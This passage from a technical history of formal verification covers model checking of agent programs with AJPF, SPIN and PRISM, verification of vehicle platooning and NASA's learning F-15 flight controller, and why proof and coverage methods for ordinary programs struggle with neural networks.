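AJPF explored a tenth as many states as the earlier Java route but still took half as long, at more than a second per state. SPIN explored about 5,000 states a second. The two Java routes can be compared only roughly, because Java PathFinder had changed in the meantime. Dennis and colleagues acknowledged that their system was slow. They attributed this to the slowness of Java PathFinder and the extra layer they had put on top of it, and considered replacing Java PathFinder with SPIN or NuSMV.

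The main benefit was that the results applied to the agent program itself, so the agent no longer needed a handmade model. However, the researchers did not verify that their interpreters follow the definitions of the languages. An agent may therefore behave differently on a language's standard interpreter, which is often faster and more up to date, than it did when AJPF checked it. Somebody also still had to write a Java program to model the agent's environment, such as a robot's surroundings.

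### Theorem proving for agents

Some researchers instead used theorem proving, which can also deal with infinitely many states. In 2002, Steven Shapiro, Yves Lespérance and Hector Levesque presented the Cognitive Agents Specification Language. It combines logical statements about what agents know and want with a program-like description of their behavior. Its verification environment used PVS, a general theorem prover, and one example was a group of agents that schedule meetings. The proofs were about these specifications, not the code of a deployed agent.

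Bordini and Álvaro Moreira published a framework in 2004 for proving how beliefs, desires and intentions are related in AgentSpeak. The SPIN translation used this framework's definitions of the three terms. But Dennis and colleagues preferred model checking for practical work, for much the same reasons as Pecheur at NASA.

### Exporting a finite-state model

AJPF spent most of its time running Java to find which states the program could reach, and it repeated this work for every property it checked. To avoid the repetition, researchers explored the program once and saved the result as a finite-state model for a faster checker. Hunter and colleagues had suggested doing this with Java PathFinder and had tried it on programs in Brahms, another agent language. *Using Agent JPF to Build Models for Other Model Checkers* (Dennis, Fisher and Webster, 2013) extended the method to all the languages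 that AJPF supports.

In the first stage, AJPF runs the program through all its possible executions. It numbers each state and records which states can follow it and whether each basic statement in the property is true there. For example, to check that an agent never believes something bad has happened, AJPF needs to record only one true-or-false value per state. The exported model omits the rest of the Java program's memory. In the second stage, another model checker, such as SPIN, searches this model.

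Two-stage verification thus starts from an actual program and ends with a finite-state model, two forms that had mostly been separate in work on AI. AJPF generates the model from the code automatically, which leaves much less room for the mistakes people make when they simplify code by hand. It had already been building such a model internally for its own checks, so the researchers argued that exporting it did little to weaken the link with the program. Using two tools could still complicate certification, because a regulator might want evidence that they work correctly, both separately and together.

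They measured the effect on speed with an agent that leads a formation of four satellites. The agent assigns positions to the satellites and waits for replies, which may arrive in any combination. The first property was that the leader never believes something bad has happened. Each later property added a condition. One such condition was that whenever the leader has told satellite 1 its position, the leader eventually believes that satellite 1 is holding that position. The times below are from a later, longer account, *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification* by Dennis, Fisher and Webster.

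| Property | AJPF alone | AJPF and SPIN together | SPIN's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 min 20 s | 11 min 21 s | 4 s |
| 3 | 15 min 27 s | 15 min 37 s | 7 s |
| 5 | 22 min 14 s | 22 min 10 s | 16 s |
| 6 | failed | 22 min 27 s | 24 s |

For a single property, exporting the model made almost no difference to the checking time. Exporting was slightly faster in the 2013 tests, taking 8 minutes 37 seconds against 9 minutes 22 seconds for the fifth property, but not in later tests. AJPF could not check the sixth property because it ran out of memory for nested calls while converting the formula into an automaton.

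This method saves time because one model can be used for several properties. The model for property 6 contains every statement that the other five need, and AJPF built it in about 22 minutes. SPIN's six runs took just over a minute in total, so checking all six properties this way should take about 23 minutes. AJPF alone needed 80 minutes for the first five.

### An unmanned aircraft with an unreliable sensor

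Exporting also lets researchers use different checkers to answer different questions. PRISM, developed mainly at the universities of Birmingham and Oxford, calculates the probability that a property holds. To use it, Dennis and colleagues had to record the probability of each random choice in the environment. They wrote a Java class that makes one random choice when the program runs normally, but under AJPF makes the checker explore every option and label each with its probability.

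They applied this to an unmanned aircraft, using an agent adapted from earlier work by Matt Webster and colleagues on evidence for certifying such aircraft. The simplest version has one goal, to fly, and three plans:

```
+!fly       : true      <- +airborne
+airborne   : true      <- normal; +normalFlight; +direction(straight)
+collision  : airborne  <- evade
```

The last plan applies when the agent comes to believe that there will be a collision. If it also believes that it is airborne, it takes evasive action. The belief about a collision comes from a sensor, which in this model detects a collision course 90% of the time.

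PRISM calculated the probability of the following property:

[](P(collision) -> <>A(ua, evade))

In words, whenever a collision is really coming, the aircraft eventually evades it. The probability of this was 90%. AJPF cannot calculate probabilities, so for comparison the researchers had it check whether the agent eventually evades whenever it believes there will be a collision. Comparing the two properties separates the agent's decisions from its sensor's errors. An agent that always responds correctly to its beliefs still fails to avoid one in ten collisions, because its sensor does not detect them.

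A more realistic version had 22 plans, divided between the aircraft and an air traffic control agent. The aircraft requests permission to taxi, line up on the runway and take off, and repeats the taxi request if air traffic control refuses it. The exported model had 42 states, and AJPF built it in three seconds. The largest extension had 408 states and took 19 seconds. PRISM needed about 1.3 seconds for each model, most of it to start up.

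The probability of evading a collision was again 90%. The researchers had put that 90% into the model themselves, so this is mainly a check that the export works. The 2013 paper has a more informative example, in which a navigation system may randomly tell the aircraft to land or change its heading. In that example, the aircraft took evasive action only 30% of the time when a collision was coming. This illustrates how competing instructions can make a system much less reliable than its sensor, but the 30% depends on invented probabilities and is not an estimate for a real aircraft.

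### Vehicle platoons

In a platoon, a professional driver leads a line of vehicles that follow automatically at a set distance. Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Formal verification of autonomous vehicle platooning*, designed and verified the software that decides when a vehicle may join or leave. To join in the middle of a platoon, a vehicle goes through these steps:

1. It asks the leader for a place in front of a particular vehicle.
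2. If the platoon is not already at its maximum length, the leader tells that vehicle to fall back. Once the gap is large enough, the leader agrees to the request.
3. The driver of the joining vehicle steers it into the platoon's lane.
4. Its automatic speed control comes on, and it approaches the vehicle ahead.
5. When it is close enough, its automatic steering comes on too, and it reports to the leader. The leader then tells the vehicle behind to close the gap.

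Two such manoeuvres at once could be dangerous. Suppose one vehicle drops back to leave while the vehicle behind it drops back to let another in. If the first leaves before the newcomer arrives, the platoon has a very large gap and might hit the newcomer while trying to close the gap. The leader therefore does not allow vehicles to join and leave at the same time.

The researchers stated three requirements for joining. A vehicle must not start changing lanes before the leader agrees. It must be in the correct lane and approach the vehicle ahead before automatic control takes over. Its automatic steering must stay off until it is close enough. To leave, a vehicle needs the leader's permission except in an emergency, and it must keep automatic control on until it reaches the maximum spacing.

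Each vehicle's software has three layers. Ordinary feedback controllers, written in MATLAB, handle speed and steering. A decision-making agent, written in Gwendolen, chooses what the vehicle should do next. Between them, an abstraction agent turns sensor readings into beliefs and decisions into instructions for the controllers. This separation made verification easier because the decision-making agent handles only a limited number of beliefs and actions, not continuous quantities such as speed.

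AJPF could check the code of this agent, but it could not handle timing and needed too much time and memory for a whole platoon. Kamali and colleagues therefore used AJPF to verify the decision-making agent of one vehicle, replacing the other vehicles with a simplified description. They used Uppaal, a model checker for finite-state models with clocks, to verify timing and the behavior of the platoon as a whole. The Uppaal results apply only to an abstract model, while the AJPF results apply to the same agent code that the researchers ran in a driving simulator and in tests on real hardware.

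The agent's plans also stay the same after verification, because BDI agents have no built-in way to learn from experience. Kamali and colleagues count this as a drawback, but it helps verification by avoiding the difficulty Pecheur saw in controllers that keep learning in service.

The proofs assume that the controllers and the vehicle's interactions with its environment work correctly. The researchers supported this assumption with simulation, road tests and an engineering analysis of the controllers, and they used any errors they found to improve the simplified descriptions. The assumption matters whenever the agent acts on a belief. For example, the rule about automatic steering guarantees only that the agent waits to turn the steering on until it believes the vehicle is close enough to the one ahead. If the distance sensor is wrong, the steering can come on too early even though the agent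 followed the rule.

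## Neural networks in safety-critical systems before 2010

Unlike agent programs, neural networks get their behavior from training, and by the early 2000s engineers wanted to use them where mistakes could kill people, for example in flight controllers and nuclear reactors. In *Verification and validation of neural networks* (2003), Taylor, Darrah and Moats concluded that networks did not fit the existing ways of developing and certifying software. Engineers usually tested a trained network on data similar to its training data, which Taylor and colleagues thought was enough for most networks but not for safety-critical ones. Several experimental alternatives existed, but none had become standard.

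In *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, published the same year, Kurd and Kelly went further and described a "complete absence" of analytical methods for certifying networks. Networks with any safety role in medicine, industry and defence therefore mostly gave advice rather than controlling anything directly.

### What a safety case would have to show

Kurd and Kelly started from the safety case, a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Defence Standard 00-55, the British military standard for safety-related software, defined such cases and distinguished arguments based on analysis from arguments based on testing. Builders of networks could offer test results but very little analysis. Kurd and Kelly listed four things that a safety case for a network should establish:

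- The network computes the intended function, or a known part of it.
- Its behavior is predictable and repeatable, so new learning does not spoil answers that were already right.
- It tolerates faulty inputs, meaning inputs outside the specified set.
- It never produces a hazardous output, meaning one outside a specified set or the intended function.

Kurd and Kelly also suggested that evidence might come from analysing individual neurons and weights, allowing learning only during development, or putting a monitor on the output. However, they left the detailed arguments to later work and gave no procedure for proving that a network met the criteria. The first criterion was especially hard to meet. They did not think that observing a network's outputs was enough, and a typical network's function is spread across its weights in a way nobody can read. They also warned that restricting a network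 to make it easier to analyse could remove the abilities that made it worth using.

### A fighter aircraft that learned in flight

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System project put learning networks on a heavily modified F-15 fighter. They were meant to help the pilot keep control after damage or the failure of a control surface. The first version had a network that engineers had trained in advance, which supplied baseline figures for the aircraft's aerodynamics, and another that kept learning during the flight. A later version, which flew in 2006, used learning networks to correct the control commands directly. It worked like this:

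1. A reference model converts the pilot's stick movements into the response that a well-behaved aircraft would show.
2. A conventional controller uses a simplified model of the F-15 to calculate which positions of the control surfaces should produce that response.
3. If the aircraft responds differently, the conventional controller corrects for the error.
4. The network learns from the same error and adds a further correction.

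Bosworth and Williams-Hayes's *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* describes how the system learned. Pitch, roll and yaw each had one small network, whose output was essentially a weighted sum of its inputs. A learning rule could change each weight 80 times a second, by an amount proportional to the error times the input for that weight. A damping term kept the weights from growing too much. The networks learned only when the error was above a threshold, which engineers set 20% higher than the errors they had seen in moderately aggressive simulated manoeuvres.

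This learning conflicted with the rules for approving aircraft software. Under DO-178B, the standard that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used, software in service had to behave as it had during verification. Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues add in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* that the standard gave no explicit guidance on adaptive systems. Pecheur had pointed out this difficulty in 2000.

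One reply was that learning software is still deterministic, because the same inputs and starting conditions always give the same result. This is true but helps less than it seems to, because a pilot may switch the network on or restart it at any point in a flight, so the starting conditions vary. Jacklin and colleagues saw the real task as showing that learning always reaches a good solution, does so within seconds, and does not make the controls swing wildly.

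Even successful control could interfere with learning. Once an aircraft flies well, the commands barely change but noise still makes the sensor readings vary, so some learning algorithms may fit the noise. Engineers could stop the learning early or add small disturbances to the commands, but these fixes were also hard to verify.

Model checkers could verify the supervisory software around a learning controller, as they had with parts of Remote Agent. They were of little use for the learning itself, which engineers described with continuous equations rather than a finite set of states.

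### Tests, a stability proof and a limiter

NASA already had a guide to the subject, *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems* (Mackall, Nelson and Schumman, 2002). For networks trained in advance, engineers were to fix the weights after training, confirm that loading them into the aircraft did not alter them, measure the smallest, largest and average error on test data, and look for unexpected jumps between the data points. The guide covered only one type of network that learns in flight and left most of the problem of verifying such networks to further research.

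For the F-15, the team wrote a test plan that listed every requirement as a "shall statement", with a scripted test for each. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, by Larson, Burken and colleagues, also mentions a mathematical proof that the control error and the weights stay within bounds. The proof uses Lyapunov's method, which defines a quantity similar to energy and shows that it cannot keep growing. However, Jacklin and colleagues point out that this theory does not give the size of the bounds or the time needed to reach them. The proof therefore could not show that a particular error would be small enough for the pilot and the airframe.

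The team's main concern was a hardover, a command that quickly moves a control surface a long way and holds it there. The network ran on a single processor with no backup, so a fault could easily cause a hardover. The first safety monitor switched the network off when the aircraft exceeded a set limit, such as a certain acceleration. In one simulated hardover, the monitor switched the network off at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. The pilots had asked for a change of no more than 2 g from steady flight.

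The team then added a "floating limiter", which kept the network's command inside a moving window. Within the window, the command could change as fast as the control surfaces could move. The window moved more slowly, so a command that kept changing in one direction soon reached the window's edge. The limiter then held the command back and stopped the learning. If this lasted a fraction of a second, the aircraft returned to its conventional controls. With the limiter, the same simulated hardover peaked at about 2.3 g.

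To check the limiter, the team simulated a hardover at every half second of each test manoeuvre, so a 20-second manoeuvre needed 40 runs. They generally did not fly a manoeuvre if any run put more than 80% of the design limit load on the airframe. The safety argument still relied on tests, but much of it now concerned a short piece of ordinary code that engineers could read, instead of the network. The limiter was sometimes too strict and switched the network off almost as soon as it started.

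NASA researchers also developed a monitor that estimated how far to trust the network at each moment. Gupta and Schumann, in *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers*, calculated a band around the network's output that should contain the correct value with 95% probability. In a simulation by Gupta, Guenther and colleagues, the band widened sharply after one of the small wings at the front of the aircraft failed, and narrowed again as the network adapted. The band's width is useful for deciding when to stop the learning or ignore the network. But the calculation relies on statistical assumptions, including that errors are normally distributed. Jacklin and colleagues also note that the band cannot distinguish the best solution from one that is only better than its close neighbours.

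The flights gave mixed results. In one series, the controller froze the left stabilator, one of the two movable tail surfaces that provide most of the pitch and roll control. A pitch command then produced only half the usual pitching effect and also rolled the aircraft. Two pilots flew in formation and rated the handling from 1 (excellent) to 10 (loss of control). With no failure, they gave ratings of 2 or 3. With the failure and no network, one pilot gave 5 and 6 at the first attempt, but both pilots gave ratings between 2 and 4 later, as they got used to it. The network usually improved the pitch response, but it made the aircraft prone to rolling oscillations when the pilot made corrections, and the ratings did not consistently improve. Burken, Hanson and colleagues report in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* that earlier flights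 had shown more promise when the simulated damage made the aircraft unstable.

### Extracting rules from the F-15's network

The structure of the first version's learning network made it possible to translate what it had learned into if-then rules, which people might then be able to check much as they had checked expert systems. The network was a Dynamic Cell Structure, a type of network in which each neuron stores a point in the space of possible inputs. Every input belongs to the neuron whose point is nearest, so the neurons divide the space into cells. During learning, the points move towards the inputs that arrive, and the network can add neurons.

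Darrah, Taylor and Skias, in *Rule Extraction From Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks*, wrote one rule for each cell. They collected all the training inputs that belonged to the cell and recorded the lowest and highest value of each input variable. These ranges became the rule's conditions. The ranges of the output variables became its conclusion. In slightly shortened and rounded form, one of their rules is:

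```
IF    Mach number is between 0.739 and 0.774
AND   altitude is between 20,271 and 21,234 feet
AND   angle of attack is between 2.15 and 2.46 degrees
AND   sideslip angle is between -0.079 and 0.004 degrees
THEN  cma is between 0.346 and 0.409
```

Here cma is one of the numbers that describe how the aircraft pitches. An engineer can compare the ranges in a rule with the written requirements. For instance, if someone had wrongly initialized the network's neurons to zero, a rule might include a Mach number or altitude of zero, far outside the range in which the system was meant to fly.

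Darrah and colleagues first tested the method on a standard set of measurements of 150 iris flowers from three species. They trained the network on 120 flowers, compared its answers on the other 30 with those of the extracted rules, and repeated this until every flower had been tested. The network and the rules agreed 82% of the time. Darrah's group then extracted rules from five networks trained on data from an F-15 simulator, which together had 7 input variables and 26 output variables, but had not yet decided how to measure the accuracy of these rules.

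The method proved nothing about the network, because the rules describe only the training data in each cell. The rule above starts at 20,271 feet, and the rule for the next cell stops at 20,264. Neither covers 20,268 feet, but the network gives an answer there. The cells are also many-sided shapes that do not match the rules' rectangular ranges. Darrah and colleagues considered describing these shapes exactly but feared that the result would be no easier to understand than the network's weights.

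They also suggested checking the rules with a model checker. But a proof about the rules would apply to the network only if the rules and the network were known to agree, and on the iris data they disagreed in almost one case in five. The rules also described the network at a single moment, so further learning could make them out of date. Extraction methods depended heavily on the type of network, and Darrah and colleagues had needed a new method for theirs.

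### From a grid of tests to a guaranteed bound

A more rigorous method came from work on aircraft fuel gauges. Software can calculate the amount of fuel in a tank from a large look-up table, and a small trained network can replace the table. In a 1999 patent application, *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*, Zakrzewski blamed networks' reputation for unpredictability on people confusing training with use. Training can be unpredictable, but a feed-forward network with fixed weights always gives the same output for the same input. Zakrzewski therefore checked only the finished network.

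The method tests the network on a grid of evenly spaced inputs and then limits what can happen between them. For this it needs a Lipschitz constant, a number K such that the outputs for two inputs never differ by more than K times the distance between the inputs:

|f(v) − f(z)| ≤ K × ‖v − z‖

It is possible to calculate such a constant from the weights. For a network with one input, one output and one hidden layer between them, a suitable value is

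K = s × (|a₁b₁| + |a₂b₂| + …)

where a is a hidden neuron's input weight, b is the weight on its output, and s is the steepest slope of the activation function.

As an invented example, a network converts the height of the fuel in metres into its mass in tonnes. It has two hidden neurons with input weights 2 and −1, and both output weights are 1. Its activation function, tanh, has a slope of at most 1. K is therefore 2 + 1 = 3, so the network's output changes by at most 3 tonnes per metre. If the table it replaces changes by at most 2 tonnes per metre, the error (the difference between the two) changes by at most 5 tonnes per metre, or 50 kg per centimetre.

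Now suppose that tests at heights of 50 cm and 60 cm both show an error of 30 kg. No height between them is more than 5 cm from a test, so the error can differ from 30 kg by at most 5 × 50 = 250 kg. It must therefore lie between −220 and 280 kg. This is too wide for a fuel gauge, but a finer grid narrows it. If the error is again 30 kg at both neighbouring test points, the limits are:

| Distance between tests | Lowest possible error | Highest possible error |
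|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | −220 kg | 280 kg |
| 1 cm | 5 kg | 55 kg |
| 1 mm | 27.5 kg | 32.5 kg |

Repeating this for every interval and taking the most extreme limits gives a bound for the whole range. Zakrzewski also gave a tighter bound that uses the slopes of the two functions at the test points and a limit on how fast those slopes can change.

The bound covers every input in the range, so this is verification and not just testing. Zakrzewski (2001), in *Verification of a trained neural network accuracy*, had already presented this method for a narrow class of networks at a conference when Kurd and Kelly wrote that analytical methods were completely absent. Hull, Ward and Zakrzewski (2002), in *Verification and validation of neural networks for safety-critical applications*, extended it to networks with several layers that use polynomials, again as replacements for look-up tables. The FAA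 was qualifying a software tool based on these methods.

What limited the method was the number of inputs more than the number of neurons. A grid that divides each input's range into 20 intervals has 21 test points per input, so n inputs need 21ⁿ tests. Zakrzewski (2004), in *Method and apparatus for randomized verification of neural nets*, estimated the time at 20 million tests a second:

| Inputs | Tests | Time |
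|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.08 million | about 0.2 seconds |
| 10 | 1.67 × 10¹³ | just under 10 days |
| 20 | 2.78 × 10²⁶ | over 400 billion years |

Twenty intervals is also a coarse grid. The formula for K adds up the effects of all the neurons as if they always changed the output in the same direction. The invented network's two neurons change it in opposite directions, so the true slope never reaches 3. In larger networks, K can overestimate the slope by much more, and the grid then has to be finer. The error bound also requires a trusted function to compare with the network, such as the fuel table, and many tasks have none.

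Zakrzewski turned to random testing for networks with many inputs. If a network fails on at least a fraction ε of all inputs, the probability that it passes M random tests is at most (1 − ε)^M. For ε = 0.000001, about 13.8 million tests bring this probability below one in a million, whether the network has 2 inputs or 200. At the speed above, these tests take less than a second. But the result is only statistical, and a small region of dangerous inputs can remain undetected. *Randomized approach to verification of neural networks* (Zakrzewski, 2004) raises the issue of whether certification authorities would accept such evidence.

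### A network as a set of automata

Zakrzewski's methods all apply to a network that has finished learning. In 2005, a group at the University of Kent instead tried to verify the learning with Uppaal, the model checker from the platoon study. They described each neuron as an automaton with three positions. In the first, it waits for signals from the previous layer. In the second, it takes five units of time to compute its output. In the third, it sends the output on and updates its weights. The neurons communicate through channels, like the processes in a Promela model.

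Their network had two input neurons, two hidden neurons and one output neuron. It had to learn XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. An answer counted as correct if the output was on the right side of 0.5. The group wanted to prove that the network would learn XOR within 5,000 units of time and then keep giving correct answers as training continued.

Uppaal could not check this property directly, so the model included another automaton to monitor the network. This automaton would move to a location called "Fail" if the network gave a wrong answer at or after the deadline. Uppaal showed that this location was unreachable and that the system could not deadlock.

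So the proof concerned learning, which was what had made the F-15 so hard to certify. But XOR has only four possible pairs of inputs, whereas a flight controller receives continuous measurements. The deadline and the five units of time were also arbitrary. In a model of this kind, every weight is part of the state and can change at each training step, so state explosion sets in quickly as the network grows. The group saw the work as a first step towards verifying controllers and planned to try other types of network next. When Pulina and Tacchella published their verification method in 2010, they applied it to a network that had already been trained.

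## Why methods for programs and finite-state models did not carry over to networks

Once training has ended, a feed-forward network is a fixed list of multiplications, additions and activation functions, which looks simpler than Remote Agent's executive. Yet the methods that worked on the executive had hardly touched networks by 2017. Seshia and colleagues gave a contemporary account of the difficulty, first in 2016 and then in their revised paper of 2017. They listed five challenges for verifying AI:

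- modelling an environment, such as rush-hour traffic, whose relevant variables nobody can list completely
- writing a specification for a learned component
- modelling a system that learns
- building solvers that are fast enough and can measure how well a system performs, as well as answer yes or no
- designing systems to be correct from the start, which includes choosing suitable training data

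The second and third challenges concern the network itself. They break down into several more specific reasons, some much stronger than others.

### Writing the specification

One of Seshia and colleagues' examples is a module in a self-driving car that distinguishes people from other objects. Its input is an array of pixel values, and nobody can state exactly which arrays show a pedestrian. Bollig makes the same point about telling dogs from cats in *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), and adds that anyone who could define the difference exactly would probably not need a network.

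General-purpose specifications do not help either. The rule checkers of the 1980s checked for contradictions and missing answers, and SPIN can check a program for deadlocks without a description of the program's purpose. A feed-forward network passes all such checks automatically, because it computes exactly one output for every input and then stops.

But people can partly specify what many networks should do. Lomuscio and Maganti trained a network to balance a pole on a moving cart. Its inputs are the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular velocity, and its outputs are scores for pushing the cart left and right. One of their specifications requires the score for pushing right to be at least 100 higher than the score for pushing left whenever the cart is near the centre of the track, the cart and the pole are moving slowly, and the pole leans between 4 and 5 degrees to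 the right.

Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, describe a similar case, the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. Its engineers wrote nine properties for the network. One is that if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network must not advise that there is no conflict.

For image classifiers, the usual substitute for a full specification is robustness. Given an image c and a small number ε, it requires that

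if ‖x − c‖ ≤ ε, then the network puts x in the same class as c

so a small change to the image does not change the answer. This needs no definition of a pedestrian. However, a network that consistently mistakes a pedestrian for a lamp post can be perfectly robust. The property also covers only images close to the chosen ones. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that there is usually no precise definition of the inputs a network will meet in use, so people approximate them with small regions around the training examples.

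Seshia and colleagues advised specifying the whole system instead. A requirement that a car keep a minimum distance from every object is easy to write and does not refer to the network. But a proof would still need a model of how objects in the street produce arrays of pixels, which brings back the problem of modelling the environment. Seshia and colleagues expect that a model allowing everything that might conceivably happen would produce too many spurious bug reports to be useful.

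### Counting the inputs

A network that takes a small greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 inputs. With 256 levels for each pixel, there are 256^784 possible images, or about 10^1888, so no computer could try them all. If the inputs are real numbers, there are infinitely many possible inputs.

Trying every input works for the very smallest networks, because a computer can represent only finitely many numbers. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, ran networks with a single input on every 32-bit number between −2 and 3 to find their largest errors. There are at most 2^32 such numbers, about 4.3 billion. The cart controller has four inputs, so there are up to 2^128 combinations, about 3.4 × 10^38, which is far too many to try.

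A network has too many possible inputs to try one by one, but that does not rule out verification, because a single proof can cover many inputs. In the first example of a neuron, one line of arithmetic covered infinitely many inputs, and SMV checked a Livingstone model with about 10^50 states by handling whole sets of states at once. SMV's binary decision diagrams are awkward for the long weighted sums in a network. Linear inequalities suit networks better, and Lomuscio and Maganti used them to describe sets of inputs and outputs.

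### On and off neurons

A ReLU neuron is on if its sum is positive. Otherwise it is off and outputs 0. Fixing which neurons are on reduces the network to a linear formula, which is easy to analyse, but there can be too many on/off patterns to check one by one. The cart controller has three hidden layers of 16 ReLU neurons, 48 in total, so there are up to 2^48 patterns, or about 2.8 × 10^14. Checking a million of them every second would take almost nine years.

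One of Bollig's examples is small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, x and y, and three hidden neurons, a, b and c:

```
a = ReLU( 0.33x + 0.20y)
b = ReLU(-0.10x + 1.13y)
c = ReLU( 1.03x - 1.03y)
output = 0.24a + 0.84b + 0.97c + 0.07
```

Bollig remarks that it is not clear what this network computes, and gives three outputs: 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. All three are close to the larger input. Three neurons allow 2^3 = 8 patterns, but only three patterns occur when both inputs are positive:

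| Inputs | Neurons that are on | Output |
|---|---|---|
| y is at least as large as x | a, b | 0.07 − 0.0048x + 0.9972y |
| y is smaller than x, but more than about 9% of it | a, b, c | 0.07 + 0.9943x − 0.0019y |
| y is less than about 9% of x | a, c | 0.07 + 1.0783x − 0.9511y |

For inputs up to 100, the first two formulas stay within 0.7 of the larger input, but the third outputs about 106.9 for the inputs 100 and 1. The three sample outputs don't show this, but a short case analysis does.

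Most of the cart controller's 2^48 patterns probably never occur either. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, studied the average number of patterns in networks with random weights. With N neurons and d inputs, they estimated it at no more than about

N^d / d!

For 48 neurons and 4 inputs, this is 48^4 / 24, or about 221,000, which is less than a billionth of 2^48. They proved a bound of this form, but with an unspecified constant. They also counted the patterns in two-dimensional slices of the input space while networks learned to recognise handwritten digits. The count started near N²/2, as the estimate predicts for two dimensions, and changed little during training.

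This is an average, so a particular network may have more patterns, and a verifier still has to determine which ones occur. The reduction also disappears when a network has more inputs than neurons, because the bound returns to 2^N. If 784 pixels fed the same 48 neurons, the bound would again be 2^48. The number of cases is therefore a much more serious obstacle for image classifiers than for small controllers. No known method avoids exponential work in the worst case, since the problem is NP-complete. But ordinary programs present the same kind of obstacle, since one with 48 independent if-statements also has 2^48 paths.

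### Weights without meanings

People who simplified programs for model checkers relied on knowing what the variables meant. The NASA group could replace two of Remote Agent's event counts with a single true/false variable because the program only compared them. Seshia and colleagues observe that in most traditional uses of verification, the system is precisely known, as a C program or a circuit, and modelling it mainly means leaving out irrelevant details.

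With a trained network, nobody can tell by reading it which details are irrelevant. Nothing about the weight 1.13 in Bollig's example suggests what it is for. Bollig contrasts this network with another of the same structure but with simple weights:

```
output = ReLU(x - y) + ReLU(y) - ReLU(-y)
```

The last two terms always add up to y, and the first adds the difference if x is larger, so the output is the larger input. A reader can work this out because the weights are simple, but training rarely produces such weights.

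However, an abstraction can be sound without being meaningful. A computer can replace each neuron's value with a range that is certain to contain it, whatever the neuron stands for. If x and y in the first network both lie between 0 and 1, then a is at most 0.53, b at most 1.13 and c at most 1.03, so the output is at most 2.15. This bound is correct but loose, because the true maximum is about 1.15. The ranges leave out that b is largest when x is 0 and c is largest when y is 0.

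Networks can be abstracted even though their variables lack meaning, but a good abstraction is harder to find. When an abstraction of a program gave a spurious counterexample, an engineer could often see which variable to restore. With a network, a verification tool has to calculate what to restore.

Aviation certification standards expect engineers to trace each requirement to the code that implements it. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that this tracing is difficult when the behavior depends on weights that people cannot interpret.

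### Full coverage from one test

Aviation engineers usually test software rather than prove it correct. They write tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code the tests exercised. Code that no test reached may do something nobody asked for. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains the measures with the decision "A or B". In the table, TF means that A is true and B is false. The levels come from the standard DO-178B, where level A is the most critical.

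| Measure | What the tests must do | Enough for "A or B" | Required at levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | execute every statement | depends on the code around it | A, B, C |
| Decision coverage | make each decision come out both true and false | TF, FF | A, B |
| Condition coverage | make each condition both true and false | TF, FT | none |
| Modified condition/decision coverage | also show that each condition can change the decision by itself | TF, FT, FF | A |

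The stricter measures catch more mistakes. If a programmer forgot B and wrote only "A", the tests TF and FF would still pass, but FT would fail. Testing every combination would be stricter still, but a decision with 36 conditions would need 2^36 tests, which would take almost 22 years at 100 tests a second. Modified condition/decision coverage can need as few as 37 tests. Hayhurst and colleagues report that some airborne software contains decisions with that many conditions.

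These measures lose almost all their value for networks. The code that runs a ReLU network looks something like this:

```
for each layer:
    for each neuron:
        sum := bias + weighted inputs
        if sum > 0:
            output := sum
        else:
            output := 0
```

If at least one neuron is on and one is off, a single run of the network's code executes every statement, and the decision "sum > 0" comes out both ways. That decision contains only one condition, so the run also achieves modified condition/decision coverage, the measure used for the most critical software. But the network's behavior depends on its weights, which are data, and code coverage does not measure data.

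In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that, for most of the networks they tested, one random input covered 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. They proposed measuring neuron coverage instead, which is the proportion of neurons that at least one test activates. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes neuron coverage as the network version of statement coverage.

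Neuron coverage is more informative than code coverage, but it can mislead. In Bollig's example, the inputs 3 and 2 turn on all three neurons, so this one test gives full neuron coverage. The output is almost exactly right, but the test misses the large errors because they occur only when neuron b is off.

Pei and colleagues tested 15 networks by searching for inputs that activated new neurons and also made similar networks disagree, and they found thousands of wrong answers. One steering network correctly turned left on a bend, but turned right, into the guardrail, when the image was slightly darker.

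The failure of coverage, a measure of testing, explains why networks lacked the usual alternative to a proof, but not why model checking and theorem proving had so little success with them. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the European aviation regulator, EASA, will at first accept no machine-learned components at the two most critical levels.

### Smooth activation functions

Before ReLU became popular, many networks used tanh or the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises in a smooth S-shape from 0 to 1. No section of either curve is straight, so such a network cannot be reduced to linear formulas by splitting it into a finite number of cases, and an exact solver for linear problems cannot handle it directly.

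A sound method can still use the fact that the sigmoid always rises. For example, if a neuron's sum lies between 0 and 1, its output lies between 0.5 and about 0.73. Zakrzewski's bound for networks that replaced look-up tables needed only the steepest slope of the activation function. These methods are sound but not complete. The problem also became less important as ReLU replaced the sigmoid and tanh in many feed-forward networks, a change Lomuscio and Maganti attribute to better training results.

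Smooth functions cause a more practical problem for program verifiers, because C programs usually call functions such as tanh from a mathematical library, and the exact results depend on the library's version. Manino and colleagues tried giving the verifiers explicit code for these functions. One library's code removed nearly all the wrong verdicts of two verifiers. Two other verifiers reached more verdicts with the same code, but most of those verdicts were wrong.

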